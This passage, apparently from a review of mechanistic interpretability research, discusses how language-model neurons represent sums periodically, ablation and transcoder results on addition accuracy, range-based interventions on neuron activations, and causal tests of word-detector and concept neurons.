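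Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, repeating every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, so no neuron represents a particular sum. Neurons with the same period T write to the same plane in the residual stream, where their outputs add up to an arrow at an angle of 360° × sum/T. For 18 + 4, the angle in the plane for period 10 is 72°. A sum of 12 gives the same angle there, but in the plane for period 20 the angle is 36° for 22 and 216° for 12.

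The plane for period 100 could in principle distinguish all the sums up to 100, but neighbouring sums are only 3.6° apart there. In the plane for period 2, neighbouring sums point in opposite directions. Two neurons are responsible for that plane, and when the researchers silenced only these two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. Someone looking for a neuron that detects "22" would call all 28 neurons unselective, even though two of them detect rather cleanly whether a sum is odd or even.

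The model got 24.1% of the additions right without the 28 neurons, far above chance, so something else supplies part of the answer. In the opposite test, most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the experiment with transcoders. In one with 131,072 units, 87 wrote to the same directions, and 63 of these had output vectors that closely matched those of addition neurons. The table shows accuracy after subtracting the units' contributions from the MLP's output.

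| Contributions removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matching units | 75.2% |
| The other 24 units | No noticeable change |
| All 87 units | 30.6% |

The paper attributes the 24 less similar units to incomplete training of the transcoder. But removing them along with the 63 lowers performance by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. One would expect this if the units all add to a shared signal, and the model tolerates losing part of that signal but fails when too little is left. Removing only the 24 would make them look irrelevant.

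### Changing part of a neuron's range

Silencing a polysemantic neuron removes everything it contributes, which makes the result hard to interpret. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes intervening only when the activation is in the range typical of one concept. The paper uses "neurons" to mean entries of a layer's output vector, not MLP neurons. It studies BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 3B on labelled texts such as film reviews and news stories.

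For each concept, they calculate an entry's mean value μ and standard deviation σ over the relevant texts. The range is

μ − τσ to μ + τσ

where τ sets the width. Suppose an entry averages 2 on business news and 5 on sport, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. With τ = 2, the range for business is 1 to 3 and the range for sport is 4 to 6, so one can suppress the entry on business news without touching it on sport.

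Haider and colleagues report that masking the entry only at some values, rather than everywhere, reduces unintended damage to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points, and by up to 14 points on Llama. Some of this benefit is expected, because an intervention that applies to fewer values should do less damage. The comparison is most informative where both methods suppress the target concept equally well.

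The approach also works only to the extent that the ranges are separate. In GPT-2, they overlap considerably in the early layers and begin to separate around layers 5 and 6. Different averages don't necessarily mean that the model assigns meanings to ranges. An entry that tends to be a little higher on sport than on business would produce two shifted bell curves, just as height does for two groups of people. The same procedure could still help answer the narrower question of whether the model depends on an MLP neuron's response to "weather", apart from its response to closing brackets.

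### Word detectors and concept neurons compared

Researchers have catalogued thousands of word detectors, but there is little causal evidence about them. The OPT catalogue combines recorded activations with output weights, and the evidence for GPT-2's unigram neurons is mainly a record of when they fire. Silencing the recurring neurons in GPT-2 small's first layer harmed the model considerably, but that group also included neurons that were not word detectors. The " an" neuron has a clear causal effect on the next word, so it is not evidence about neurons that detect the current word.

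Researchers have tested neurons associated with abstract properties more directly. Besides the work on capitals and addition, they have silenced the French neuron, overwritten the sentiment unit and suppressed BERT's plural neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested the 41 neurons in Gemma 3 27B that they had linked to apology and distress. They multiplied the neurons' output vectors by −4 and repeated the conversations with impossible puzzles. The average distress rating fell from 5.1 to 3.9 out of 10, and the share of conversations rated at least 5 fell from 66% to 31%, while scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same. Reversing and enlarging the outputs shows that the neurons can influence the behaviour, but setting the outputs to zero would better test whether the model needs the neurons.

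The two bodies of evidence are hard to compare because researchers usually chose the neurons in different ways. They chose word detectors by when they fire, so the detectors' selectivity is well documented but their importance is not. They chose the neurons for facts, capitals and addition by their effects, so these neurons are expected to matter, but their labels are doubtful. The French neuron is more informative than either kind because researchers chose it for its activations and then silenced it. Silencing it had a clear effect in the smallest Pythia model and almost none in the largest one tested.

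Researchers could run the same test on word detectors. In OPT, they could silence the detectors for "weather" and check whether the model becomes more likely to repeat the word. They would need to silence the detectors one at a time and then all together, because a near-duplicate could hide the effect of silencing just one.
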